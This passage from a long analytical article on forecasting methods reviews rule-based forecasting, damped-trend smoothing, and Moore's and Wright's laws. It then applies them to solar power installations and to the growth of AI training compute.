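The gain also depended on how clear the forces were. Both coders considered them clear for 79 series, and treating those forces as unknown would have raised the six-year error by about 17%. For the other 25 series, using the codes made the forecasts slightly worse. An analyst who is unsure about the forces should probably code them as unknown.

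### Contrary series

The most independently tested rule concerns contrary series, whose past trend runs against the causal forces. Over six years, the error of Holt's method was 0.52 times that of the no-change forecast on the 84 reinforcing series from the M-competition, 0.67 times on the 22 series with unknown forces, and 1.10 times on the 20 contrary series. Ignoring the trend would therefore have been more accurate on the contrary series.

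Armstrong and Collopy repeated the comparison on contrary series from four other data sets, which covered epidemics in China, consumer product sales, US Navy personnel, and a mixture of economic and demographic figures. The long lead time was six years for the annual data and 18 quarters for the Navy data.

| MdAPE on contrary series (%) | One period: Holt's | No change | Long lead time: Holt's | No change |
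|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese epidemics | 27.7 | 25.0 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
| Product sales | 9.3 | 7.6 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| Economic and demographic | 5.5 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Navy personnel | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 12.8 |

Holt's method did worse in all eight comparisons, by 11% to 25% one period ahead and by 56% to 120% at the long lead time. The evidence is weaker than it would normally be with 943 short-range forecasts, because 688 of them came from just nine Navy series. Still, the result was the same in all four data sets, which have little in common.

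This is evidence for the simple instruction to ignore a contrary trend. It does not test the milder 1992 rules.

### One damped trend against 99 rules

Seven years after the original test, Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, compared RBF with a single method that Gardner and Eddie McKenzie had published in 1985. It is Holt's method with one extra constant, φ, which shrinks the trend each year. With *y* for the data, *L* for the level, *T* for the trend and *h* for the lead time, the equations are:

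- *e*ₜ = *y*ₜ − (*L*ₜ₋₁ + φ*T*ₜ₋₁)
- *L*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ + φ*T*ₜ₋₁ + *a* × *e*ₜ
- *T*ₜ = φ*T*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *e*ₜ
- *F* = *L*ₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × *T*ₜ

Here *e* is the error in the latest one-year forecast, and *a* and *b* determine how much of it is added to the level and the trend. The method is the same as Holt's if φ is 1, and the forecast is flat if φ is 0.

If the level is 100, the trend is 10 a year and φ is 0.8, the forecast is 108 for year one and about 130 for year six, and it never passes 140. Holt's method would give 110 and 160, with no upper limit.

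A computer search chooses the three constants that best fit the past data, so nobody has to code causal forces. Gardner still used some judgment in the test, cutting irrelevant early data from 16 of the 126 series after looking at charts.

| MdAPE (%) | Damped trend | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, V1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 year, V2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 1 year, V3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 year, all 90 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
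| 6 years, V1 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| 6 years, V2 | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| 6 years, V3 | 12.8 | 14.2 |
| 6 years, all 90 | 14.8 | 11.9 |

One year ahead, rule-based forecasting and the damped trend are practically tied. The damped trend's lead of 0.2 points is smaller than the variation from Gardner's fitting choices. On the full 126 series, its one-year error ranged from 2.6% to 3.4%, depending on how he treated outliers and early data and which measure of fit he minimized. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer 99 rules to one short set of equations for forecasts a year ahead.

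For forecasts six years ahead, RBF's error was about a fifth lower than the damped trend's overall, but all of that advantage came from V1 and V2. The damped trend was more accurate in V3, the only set used to test the published rules.

Gardner suggests that V1 and V2 contained more irregular series, which RBF handled better. One was General Motors, which Collopy and Armstrong used to show how their rules work. Its sales had fallen before the forecast period, so the damped trend projected a further decline, but sales then rose steeply. Excluding General Motors and one other series reduces the damped trend's six-year error in V1 from 16.9% to 12.3%. RBF may be better at long lead times when a series has just changed unusually, but the evidence comes from few series. Gardner did not have RBF's errors for individual series and could not test whether any of the differences were significant.

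Gardner's tables also show how much the accuracy of a plain average depends on the methods included. Vokurka, Flores and Pearce had averaged a different set of methods with equal weights, and their average had a one-year error of 6.9% on the same 90 series. This was almost twice the error of the average in the 1992 test and worse than a forecast of no change.

### A version without subject knowledge

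The M3-competition, a successor to the first contest, was a much larger test of RBF, with 3,003 series, including quarterly and monthly ones. Coding them by hand would have taken more than 200 hours, so Adya and colleagues coded six features automatically. Because the labels were vague, they treated all causal forces as unknown.

They also dropped Brown's smoothing, which reduced the rule base from 99 rules to 64. Accuracy fell only slightly in a check on the 36 series of V3, where the MdAPE rose from 2.5% to 2.8% one year ahead and from 12.9% to 13.9% six years ahead.

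Armstrong and colleagues report that this reduced version was still substantially more accurate than both the no-change and equal-weights forecasts on M3's annual series. In the 1992 results, RBF had no advantage for series with unknown forces, but those results covered only 22 such series, and Adya and colleagues had since recalibrated the damping for this situation.

On quarterly and monthly data, RBF did not improve on equal weights. While preparing for the contest, Adya and colleagues found that Holt's method alone consistently beat RBF when forecasting one to five periods ahead. They therefore added a rule that initially gives Holt's method all the weight in the short-range trend if the series is smooth and its trends agree.

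The recalibrated damping shows why rules need care when applied to a different kind of data. Alongside the 40% a year for annual series with unknown forces, Adya and colleagues settled on 10% a quarter for quarterly data and 3% a month for monthly data. These compound to 34% and 31% a year, so the three settings are fairly similar. But an analyst who applied the 40% rate every month would remove almost the whole trend within half a year.

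The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* reports that M3's conclusions were similar to those of the earlier contests, although it tested more methods and its organizers made a point of including neural-network researchers. One of the most accurate entries, the Theta method, was very simple. It is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus a fixed trend with half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

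### What the tests leave open

Collopy and Armstrong acknowledged that they had tested only annual data, which tend to have strong trends and stable patterns. They also noted that some of the rules applied to none of the 126 series and others to only a few, so the tests provide little or no evidence about those rules.

The M-competition data were also familiar to forecasting researchers by 1992. The rules drew on the thinking of five experts, including Makridakis, who had organized the contest. Collopy and Armstrong acknowledge that they may have learned rules that work only on this kind of data. The sample was also small, especially compared with later contests such as *The M4 Competition*, which covered 100,000 series and 61 methods.

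The length of the series matters most for AI. Even with six years withheld, half of the series in the 1992 test had at least 15 years of data. In an unpublished analysis of annual product sales, Armstrong and colleagues found that a much simpler rule, forecasting no change, was hard to beat when a series had fewer than eight observations. An annual series of frontier training compute that began in 2020 would have only seven observations by the end of 2026, but the no-change rule would fail badly on it because training compute grows fivefold a year.

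### The golden rule and its critics

Armstrong later tried to condense decades of forecasting research into one principle. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, advise forecasters to be conservative, which they define as staying consistent with what is known about the situation and about forecasting methods. A checklist of 28 guidelines spells this out. Four of them tell forecasters to be cautious about a trend if:

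- the series is variable or unstable
- the trend conflicts with the causal forces
- the lead time is longer than the historical record
- the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions

The three researchers found 105 papers with relevant comparisons and counted 102 as supporting the guidelines. Following a guideline reduced error by 31% on average. But seven of the 28 guidelines have no evidence, and for each of ten others the estimated gain comes from a single paper.

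For contrary series, Armstrong and Collopy wrote that paper themselves. For long lead times, it is a study of new drugs, in which using the average sales growth of similar products reduced error by 43% compared with a standard marketing model. The study is good evidence for looking at similar cases, but it did not test damping. The article also gives RBF's one-year advantage over equal weights as 18%, whereas the 1992 paper gives 13%.

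The same journal issue carried four commentaries. In one, *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept most of the advice but argue that it holds only for the average situation. In their reanalysis of 998 long monthly series from M3, the damped trend was the most accurate method overall, and ARIMA, a more complex family of statistical models, came second. On stable series, where the ranking of methods changed little over time, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods such as Holt's. They conclude that a forecaster who studies the data first can do better than one who automatically chooses the conservative option.

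Their other counterexample concerns gasoline prices. The checklist recommends shrinking the estimated effects of explanatory variables, and in the extreme case all variables get the same weight. Fildes and Petropoulos compared such a model with an ordinary regression, which estimates each weight from the data. The equal-weights model did worse overall, especially with long records and long lead times. It was marginally better only with 24 months of data and forecasts no more than six months ahead.

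Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) reply in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* that the M3 example favors their rule, because the damped trend method follows most of the relevant guidelines and was the most accurate. But Fildes and Petropoulos had classed the same method as partly breaking the rule, because it allows for trends and seasons. A forecasting contest can hardly test the principle if experts cannot agree beforehand on which method is conservative. Goodwin (2015) also thinks, in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, that the word "conservative" and the idea of a single golden rule may mislead people.

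Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, question how widely the rule applies and raise the problem of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues reply that forecasters should supply expected values and confidence intervals and let decision makers weigh costs and benefits. They agree that research is still needed to establish whether the rule applies to estimates of uncertainty.

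In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) doubts that forecasters can recognize a change in causal forces as it happens, or know when a contrary trend has become the new normal. Gardner also thinks it too cautious to damp a trend just because the forecast period is longer than the historical record. For example, airlines have asked Gardner for long-range forecasts of how many frequent-flyer miles customers will redeem. Mergers and policy changes had made much of the history irrelevant, but there were strong reasons to expect growth.

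Green and colleagues defend the contrary-series rule by citing five comparative studies, but these appear to be the five data sets in a single paper by Armstrong and Collopy. On long lead times, Green and colleagues reply that nobody should have much confidence in a forecast of dramatic change over 50 years based on five years of data.

Gardner would fit the damped trend first and let the data determine φ, but he acknowledges that this method may forecast too little growth when a trend is strong. Armstrong, Green and Graefe make a similar exception. They first defined conservatism as forecasting less change, but dropped that definition because a large change sometimes fits the evidence better. Their example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. They argue that forecasting a slowdown would not be conservative without strong evidence that the causes had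 changed. The M3 data contain few trends of this kind. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped trend to all 3,003 series, φ was 1, meaning no damping, in only about 12% of cases.

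## Do trend rules hold up for fast-changing technologies?

Technology costs often change exponentially for decades, which is rare among the series used in economic forecasting contests. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that solar module prices had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980, and their data show transistor prices falling about 40% a year over nearly four decades. Researchers have backtested simple trend rules on dozens of such records. These tests matter for AI because the technologies changed quickly and the outcomes are already known.

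### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

*c* = *B*e^(−*rt*)

Here *c* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, *t* is time in years, *r* is the rate of decline and *B* is a constant.

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for airplanes. It links cost to cumulative production, *x*, which is the number of units ever made:

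*c* = *Bx*^(−*w*)

The exponent *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*).

Moore's law implies that costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does, while Wright's law implies that they fall because people learn by making things, and so stop falling if production stops. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidize a new technology.

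Past data seldom show whether cost falls with time (Moore's law) or with cumulative production (Wright's law), because the production of most technologies has grown exponentially. If cumulative production is *x* = *A*e^(*gt*), then *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*. Substituting this into Moore's law, where cost is proportional to e^(−*rt*), makes cost proportional to *x*^(−*r*/*g*), which is Wright's law with exponent *w* = *r*/*g*. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues credit this argument to Sahal in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They checked it on 62 technologies and found that the measured values of *w* were close to *r*/*g*.

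Suppose costs fall at a rate *r* of 0.10 a year and production grows at a rate *g* of 0.30. Cumulative production then doubles every 2.3 years, and the Wright's law exponent *w* is one-third, so each doubling cuts costs by 21%. Moore's law predicts the same 21% drop over 2.3 years. The two forecasts differ only if production growth changes. If *g* fell to 0.10, Wright's law would predict a decline of about 3% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

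### Which rule forecasts better?

Nagy and colleagues used annual data covering 10 to 39 years for chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products, such as beer. They fitted each of five rules to the data before a past date, forecast the years after it, and repeated this for many dates. This produced 37,745 forecast errors in total.

They had started with six but dropped the one that combined time and cumulative production because, although it fitted past data well, it made large and erratic errors on later data.

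Wright's law was the most accurate rule, closely followed by Moore's law, which did slightly worse at long lead times, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Errors grew at nearly the same rate for all five rules. Judging by the published error model, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so a forecaster has more to gain from knowing how erratic a technology is than from picking the best rule.

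Wright's law also has a practical disadvantage. It predicts cost from cumulative production, so forecasting cost at a given date requires forecasting production too. The comparison it narrowly won did not count the error from that extra step. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

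### How quickly should the uncertainty grow?

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a forecasting method that also gives the likely size of its errors. In their model, *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, changes each year by an average amount, μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. This is a random walk with drift, and the no-change forecast is the special case in which μ is zero.

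The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each year of lead time, *h*. With *n* yearly changes on record:

- estimated μ = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₙ)/*n*
- *F* = *y*ₜ + *h* × estimated μ

Two things can go wrong. The first is new shocks. Each has a variance of *K*², so *h* independent shocks have a combined variance of *hK*². The forecaster may also have misjudged the trend. An average of *n* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*n*, and because the same mistake enters the forecast *h* times, it contributes *h*²*K*²/*n*. The total is:

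error variance = *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*n*)

The second term is larger when the lead time exceeds the length of the record. Armstrong, Green and Graefe advise shrinking the trend in that situation, while Farmer and Lafond's method keeps the trend unchanged and widens the interval.

The table compares a record of eight yearly changes with one of thirty. In both cases *K* is 0.15, the figure for solar modules. Because a forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same data, the calculation uses Student's *t* distribution, which gives wider intervals for short records. Multiplying and dividing the forecast by an entry gives the two ends of its 95% interval.

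| Lead time | Eight yearly changes | Thirty yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 years | 19 | 5.9 |

If costs have been falling by 10% a year, the forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost. With thirty yearly changes in the data, the forecast interval runs from 12% to 113%. With eight, it runs from 7% to 198%, so the analyst can't rule out that the cost will nearly double.

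Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, so that even short series would yield many forecasts. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected. This is probably because shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for this, the ten-year factors in the table rise to roughly 9 and 4.5. The corrected method matched the observed errors well, but they had chosen the correction's strength to fit those errors, so the test is more convincing on how errors grow than on how large they are.

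The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although there were fewer data. Using longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, made the forecasts more accurate. If rates of progress often changed completely, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

Starting from the latest value also worked better on average than starting from a fitted trend line, especially at short lead times. Nagy and colleagues had used fitted lines, so their forecast of solar electricity costs from 2009, made after several years of rising costs, began with a sharp drop to the line.

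These results have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting from the middle of a record could not have known which ones to remove. The results therefore apply best to technologies already known to be improving steadily.

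Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its *K* was 0.83, more than five times the figure for solar modules. A forecaster who used the *K* for solar modules to forecast a technology like DNA sequencing would give far too narrow intervals.

### Trend rules against expert estimates

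Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared versions of Moore's and Wright's laws with expert elicitation (structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of likely values). They checked forecasts from various past years against 2019 costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an EU research summary, lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell.

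The trend rules were more accurate. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their median forecasts were also closer in five of the six cases, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research center that took part. The experts' ranges tended to be narrower, so overconfidence explains part of the result. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier reviews in which outcomes also fell outside experts' ranges too often.

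Six technologies is a small sample, and they aren't independent, since the same policies and boom in clean energy affected most of them. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

Both approaches underestimated progress. In five of the six cases, the median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs. An undamped trend was too cautious for these technologies, so damping it would have made the forecasts worse.

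### Predicting events instead of costs

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts that a military technology would exist by a certain date, nearly always 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a successfully tested prototype, and could give partial credit.

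The forecasts scored 0.76 out of 1 on average. Those about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti report that Albright found a similar gap in 2002. Among forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this gap to the steady trends in capability and cost that computing already had by 1967, which forecasters could follow.

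Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) found much lower hit rates. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the forecasts scored in that study were right at lead times of up to ten years, and only 14% at longer ones. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. Fye et al. counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the lead time either side of the predicted year. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's assessors would count that as correct, but Fye et al. would count it as wrong because the weapon appeared more than seven years before the start of the accepted window.

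Kott and Perconti's figure also depends on how they selected and edited forecasts. They excluded statements too vague to judge and removed caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". The final list included opposing forecasts about laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, so some were likely to be right whatever happened. They also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they call perhaps the study's most serious limitation.

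A hit rate also means little without a baseline. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981, half of which forecasters had expected to occur within 30 years. The forecasters got 13 right, or 72%, but coin tosses would have got nine right on average. The military forecasts have no such baseline, so it is unclear from the 0.76 hit rate how much the forecasters knew beyond what was already in development.

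### Solar power and the cost of expecting a plateau

From 2002 to 2010, editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, but it added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Greenpeace's news site, Unearthed. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the 2018 edition's main scenario again projected that annual additions would decline steadily until 2035. In 2025 the world added 634 gigawatts.

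*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant annual additions, in effect a no-change forecast. Updating the starting point corrected the last error, but the IEA still assumed almost no growth in additions, so its next forecast was bound to be too low as long as additions kept growing.

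A policy scenario that is ten times too low within five years is of little use for planning, even if it is not meant as a forecast. The IEA says these scenarios only show where existing policies would lead, which explains some of the gap. In 2022, for instance, the agency raised its forecast for renewable power after governments responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine with new policies. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, calculated that the expected growth was 76% higher than in the forecast two years earlier.

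The agency did much better on slow-changing quantities. According to pv magazine's summary, a review of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewables, especially solar, were far too low. The agency's good record on slow-changing quantities therefore did not indicate how well it would forecast a fast-changing one.

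Forecasts based on logistic curves and other S-curves can contain the same mistake. Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, backtested up to 72 model variants on the spread of eight energy technologies in Europe. No variant was best everywhere, but those using the logistic curve did worst on average. A combination that gave more weight to variants with better past performance was more accurate than any single variant. Even so, actual adoption of solar power, heat pumps and electric cars tended to exceed the combination's median forecast.

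### Trends that did bend

The solar trend reversed in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new solar power for the year, a fall of 14% and the first in more than a decade. Extrapolating the average growth from 2015 to 2025, about 29% a year, would have given 817 gigawatts, almost 50% above the IEA's figure. The no-change forecast, which had performed badly for years, would have given 634 gigawatts, only 16% above it.

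Slowing growth had given some warning of the fall. New installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. But a forecast that continued the 12% rate would still have been about 710 gigawatts. The main cause of the fall was a Chinese reform in 2025 that made solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices.

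Analysts who followed the reform did better than the trend line, but they underestimated the decline in solar installations. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) traces the revisions at BloombergNEF, an energy research company. In early 2025 it expected 753 gigawatts for 2026. By December 2025 it had cut this to 649 and was predicting a slight decline, with China slowing. By the end of November 2026 its estimate was 556.

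Other trends have slowed for longer. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first, and later every two years. A forecaster who assumed yearly doubling for a decade after the change would have predicted 1,024-fold growth instead of 32-fold. The airspeed record stopped rising altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engine, each improving to its limits before a better one replaced it, until the last reached about 3,500 kilometers an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands.

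A long exponential trend may consist of many S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* explains the steady progress of computer chips this way, as a series of innovations that each took off and leveled off. The forecaster has to judge whether another innovation will arrive before the current one levels off, and a curve fitted to the current one gives no information about when the next will arrive.

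The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests Lindy's law as a default for trends that the forecaster does not understand. Under this rule, a trend is expected, on average, to last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted *n* years has an *n*/(*n* + *h*) chance of lasting at least *h* more. A thirty-year trend therefore has a 75% chance of surviving another decade, and an eight-year trend has a 44% chance. The rule is a useful check on overconfidence, but the essay supports it with a thought experiment about geysers instead of a backtest. The result also depends on when the analyst thinks the trend began.

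### Should a forecaster damp these trends?

Farmer and Lafond's data also contained breaks like these, yet undamped forecasts showed no significant bias for the first 11 years. If technology trends generally faded as quickly as many economic ones, those forecasts would have overestimated progress much sooner. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies compared damped and undamped trends on the same technologies. The forecasts did slightly overestimate progress at longer lead times, so light damping might help there.

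Heavy damping would have failed badly. For series with unknown causal forces, Adya and colleagues chose to damp the trend by 40% a year, which limits the total change in a forecast to two and a half years' worth of the initial trend. For solar modules in 1980, with costs falling by 10% a year, the forecast would never have dropped more than about 22% below the starting price. By 2013 the actual price had fallen by roughly 96%.

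An analyst in 1980 could have avoided this by coding the causal forces as decay, since manufacturers were finding cheaper methods. The original rules hardly damp a steady trend that agrees with its causal forces. That part of rule-based forecasting fits the technology record well, but there is no basis for assuming that the 40% setting holds outside economic series.

The best-supported starting point for a fast-improving technology is therefore to project the logarithm from its latest value, without heavy damping, and widen the interval with lead time using Farmer and Lafond's formula. The intervals still depend on measuring the same thing throughout. Television sets, for example, improved so much that their price understates the progress, but Farmer and Lafond found that correcting all their series for such changes would take too much work.

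## Can the growth of AI computing power be forecast by rule?

Training compute is more like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data than any other AI series is. Its unit has stayed the same, and it has grown exponentially for more than a decade. Researchers published growth rates for it in 2018, 2022 and 2024, and comparing these with later models shows how well each would have worked as a forecasting rule. The 2018 rate was far too high, the 2022 rate for large models was far too low, and the 2024 rate has been about right so far, though it is getting harder to check.

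### Three growth rates and how they did

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* put the doubling time for AI compute at 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. The estimate was based on 15 systems, ranging from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute.

Developers seldom published the number of operations, so OpenAI estimated it either by counting the operations in a model's design or by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the utilization. Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves, and OpenAI usually assumed it was a third. For AlexNet, which ran on two chips for five or six days, the two methods' results differed by 7%. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, which matters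 little when the total rise is 300,000-fold.

OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. But its co-founder Greg Brockman told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years (quoted in Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

By May 2020, when GPT-3 came out, the trend of computing power doubling every 3.4 months was already failing. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that the trend line implied about 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days for the largest model at that date, where one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used about 3,600. A forecaster who started from the latest record would have done much worse. AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,900 petaFLOP/s-days in October 2017, and doubling that every 3.4 months gives about a million by May 2020. Starting from the latest value worked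 well for technology costs, but a record training run can be a one-off, as AlphaGo Zero was.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and found a likely reason for the missed forecast. Compute for ordinary models had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015 a few companies began training models that were 10 to 100 times larger, and compute for those doubled roughly every ten months. A single line from ordinary models in 2012 to giant ones in 2017 is steeper than either trend because it includes the jump between them. A line that starts after the jump is too flat, which is how another researcher, Lyzhov, had arrived at a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

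The ten-month doubling time came from only 16 models. Sevilla and colleagues chose them by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Later evidence suggests it probably was. Their trend for large models stood at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP at the start of 2022 and would have reached 4 × 10²⁴ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

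By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates. It now defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at release, and recommended a growth rate of four to five times a year. To check this rate, it projected forward from GPT-3 to December 2023. Fourfold growth gave 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth gave 8 × 10²⁵, on either side of Gemini Ultra's training compute. Gemini Ultra had helped to determine the rate, however, so this was not a fair backtest. Data from before GPT-3 gave yearly growth of 3.2 times for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Projecting at those rates would have given about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. The outcome falls within that range, but the upper forecast is 15 times the lower one.

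Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a fairer test. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known training run. The 2024 rule, starting from Gemini Ultra, gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | Doubling time | Forecast (FLOP) | Outcome (FLOP) | Error in doublings | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rate | 3.4 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ in May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 2.5 too high | 1.0 too low |
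| 2022 rate, large models | 9.9 months | 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 too low | 6.0 too low |
| 2024 rate | 5.2 to 6 months | 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 too low to 0.4 too high | 3.3 too low |

The no-change forecast was more accurate than the 2018 rate, which had been measured just as a few very large projects pushed up the record. It was much less accurate than the other two. Each row has only one outcome, and the 2024 rule's forecast extended just 14 months past its publication.

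Epoch AI estimates that training compute is currently growing fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate puts the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Outsiders may be unable to check this forecast because companies often don't publish the figures. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every 2026 release in the sample.

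A correct compute forecast can also be a poor guide to which model is best. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet in assessments it did not perform markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### What a 3.4-month doubling would have cost

Simple arithmetic could have ruled out the 2018 rate of compute growth as a long-range forecast that same year. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

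Carey took $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, as the most that even a government would spend. That is 20,000 times $10 million, or 4.3 tenfold increases, so spending would reach that limit in five to six years if the trend continued. A company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit in about four years, sooner than Brockman's five. Much cheaper specialized hardware could extend the trend by three or four years, but Carey thought the trend could hardly last more than a decade.

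Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise with cloud prices of about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. The cost would have passed $450 billion by October 2024 and exceeded US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP by May 2027.

They were right that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They also expected AI progress to depend less on scale after that. This prediction has held up less well, because compute for the largest models kept growing four- or fivefold a year. Forecasters can use an affordability limit to rule out a growth rate, but not to predict the rate that will follow.

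### Forecasting the parts separately

Carey splits compute into spending and operations per dollar, so a forecaster can extrapolate each separately and multiply the results. In Epoch AI's latest figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the fivefold growth measured directly.

The match depends on which cost estimate the forecaster uses. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Combined with the same chip trend, this implies that compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Over three years, that amounts to 46-fold growth, compared with 141-fold under the other cost estimate.

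The other split is the one OpenAI used to estimate compute in the first place:

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × training time

Epoch AI measured the yearly growth of each component of training compute among large models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold, chip speed 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Utilization appears to have grown about 1.1-fold, based on the few available figures. Multiplying these rates gives 4.0-fold yearly growth in compute, compared with 4.2-fold when compute is measured directly. Splitting compute into components did not make the estimate more precise, since for models with data on chips, speed and time, the product had an 80% interval of 3.6 to 4.9, wider than the 3.7 to 4.6 for the direct trend.

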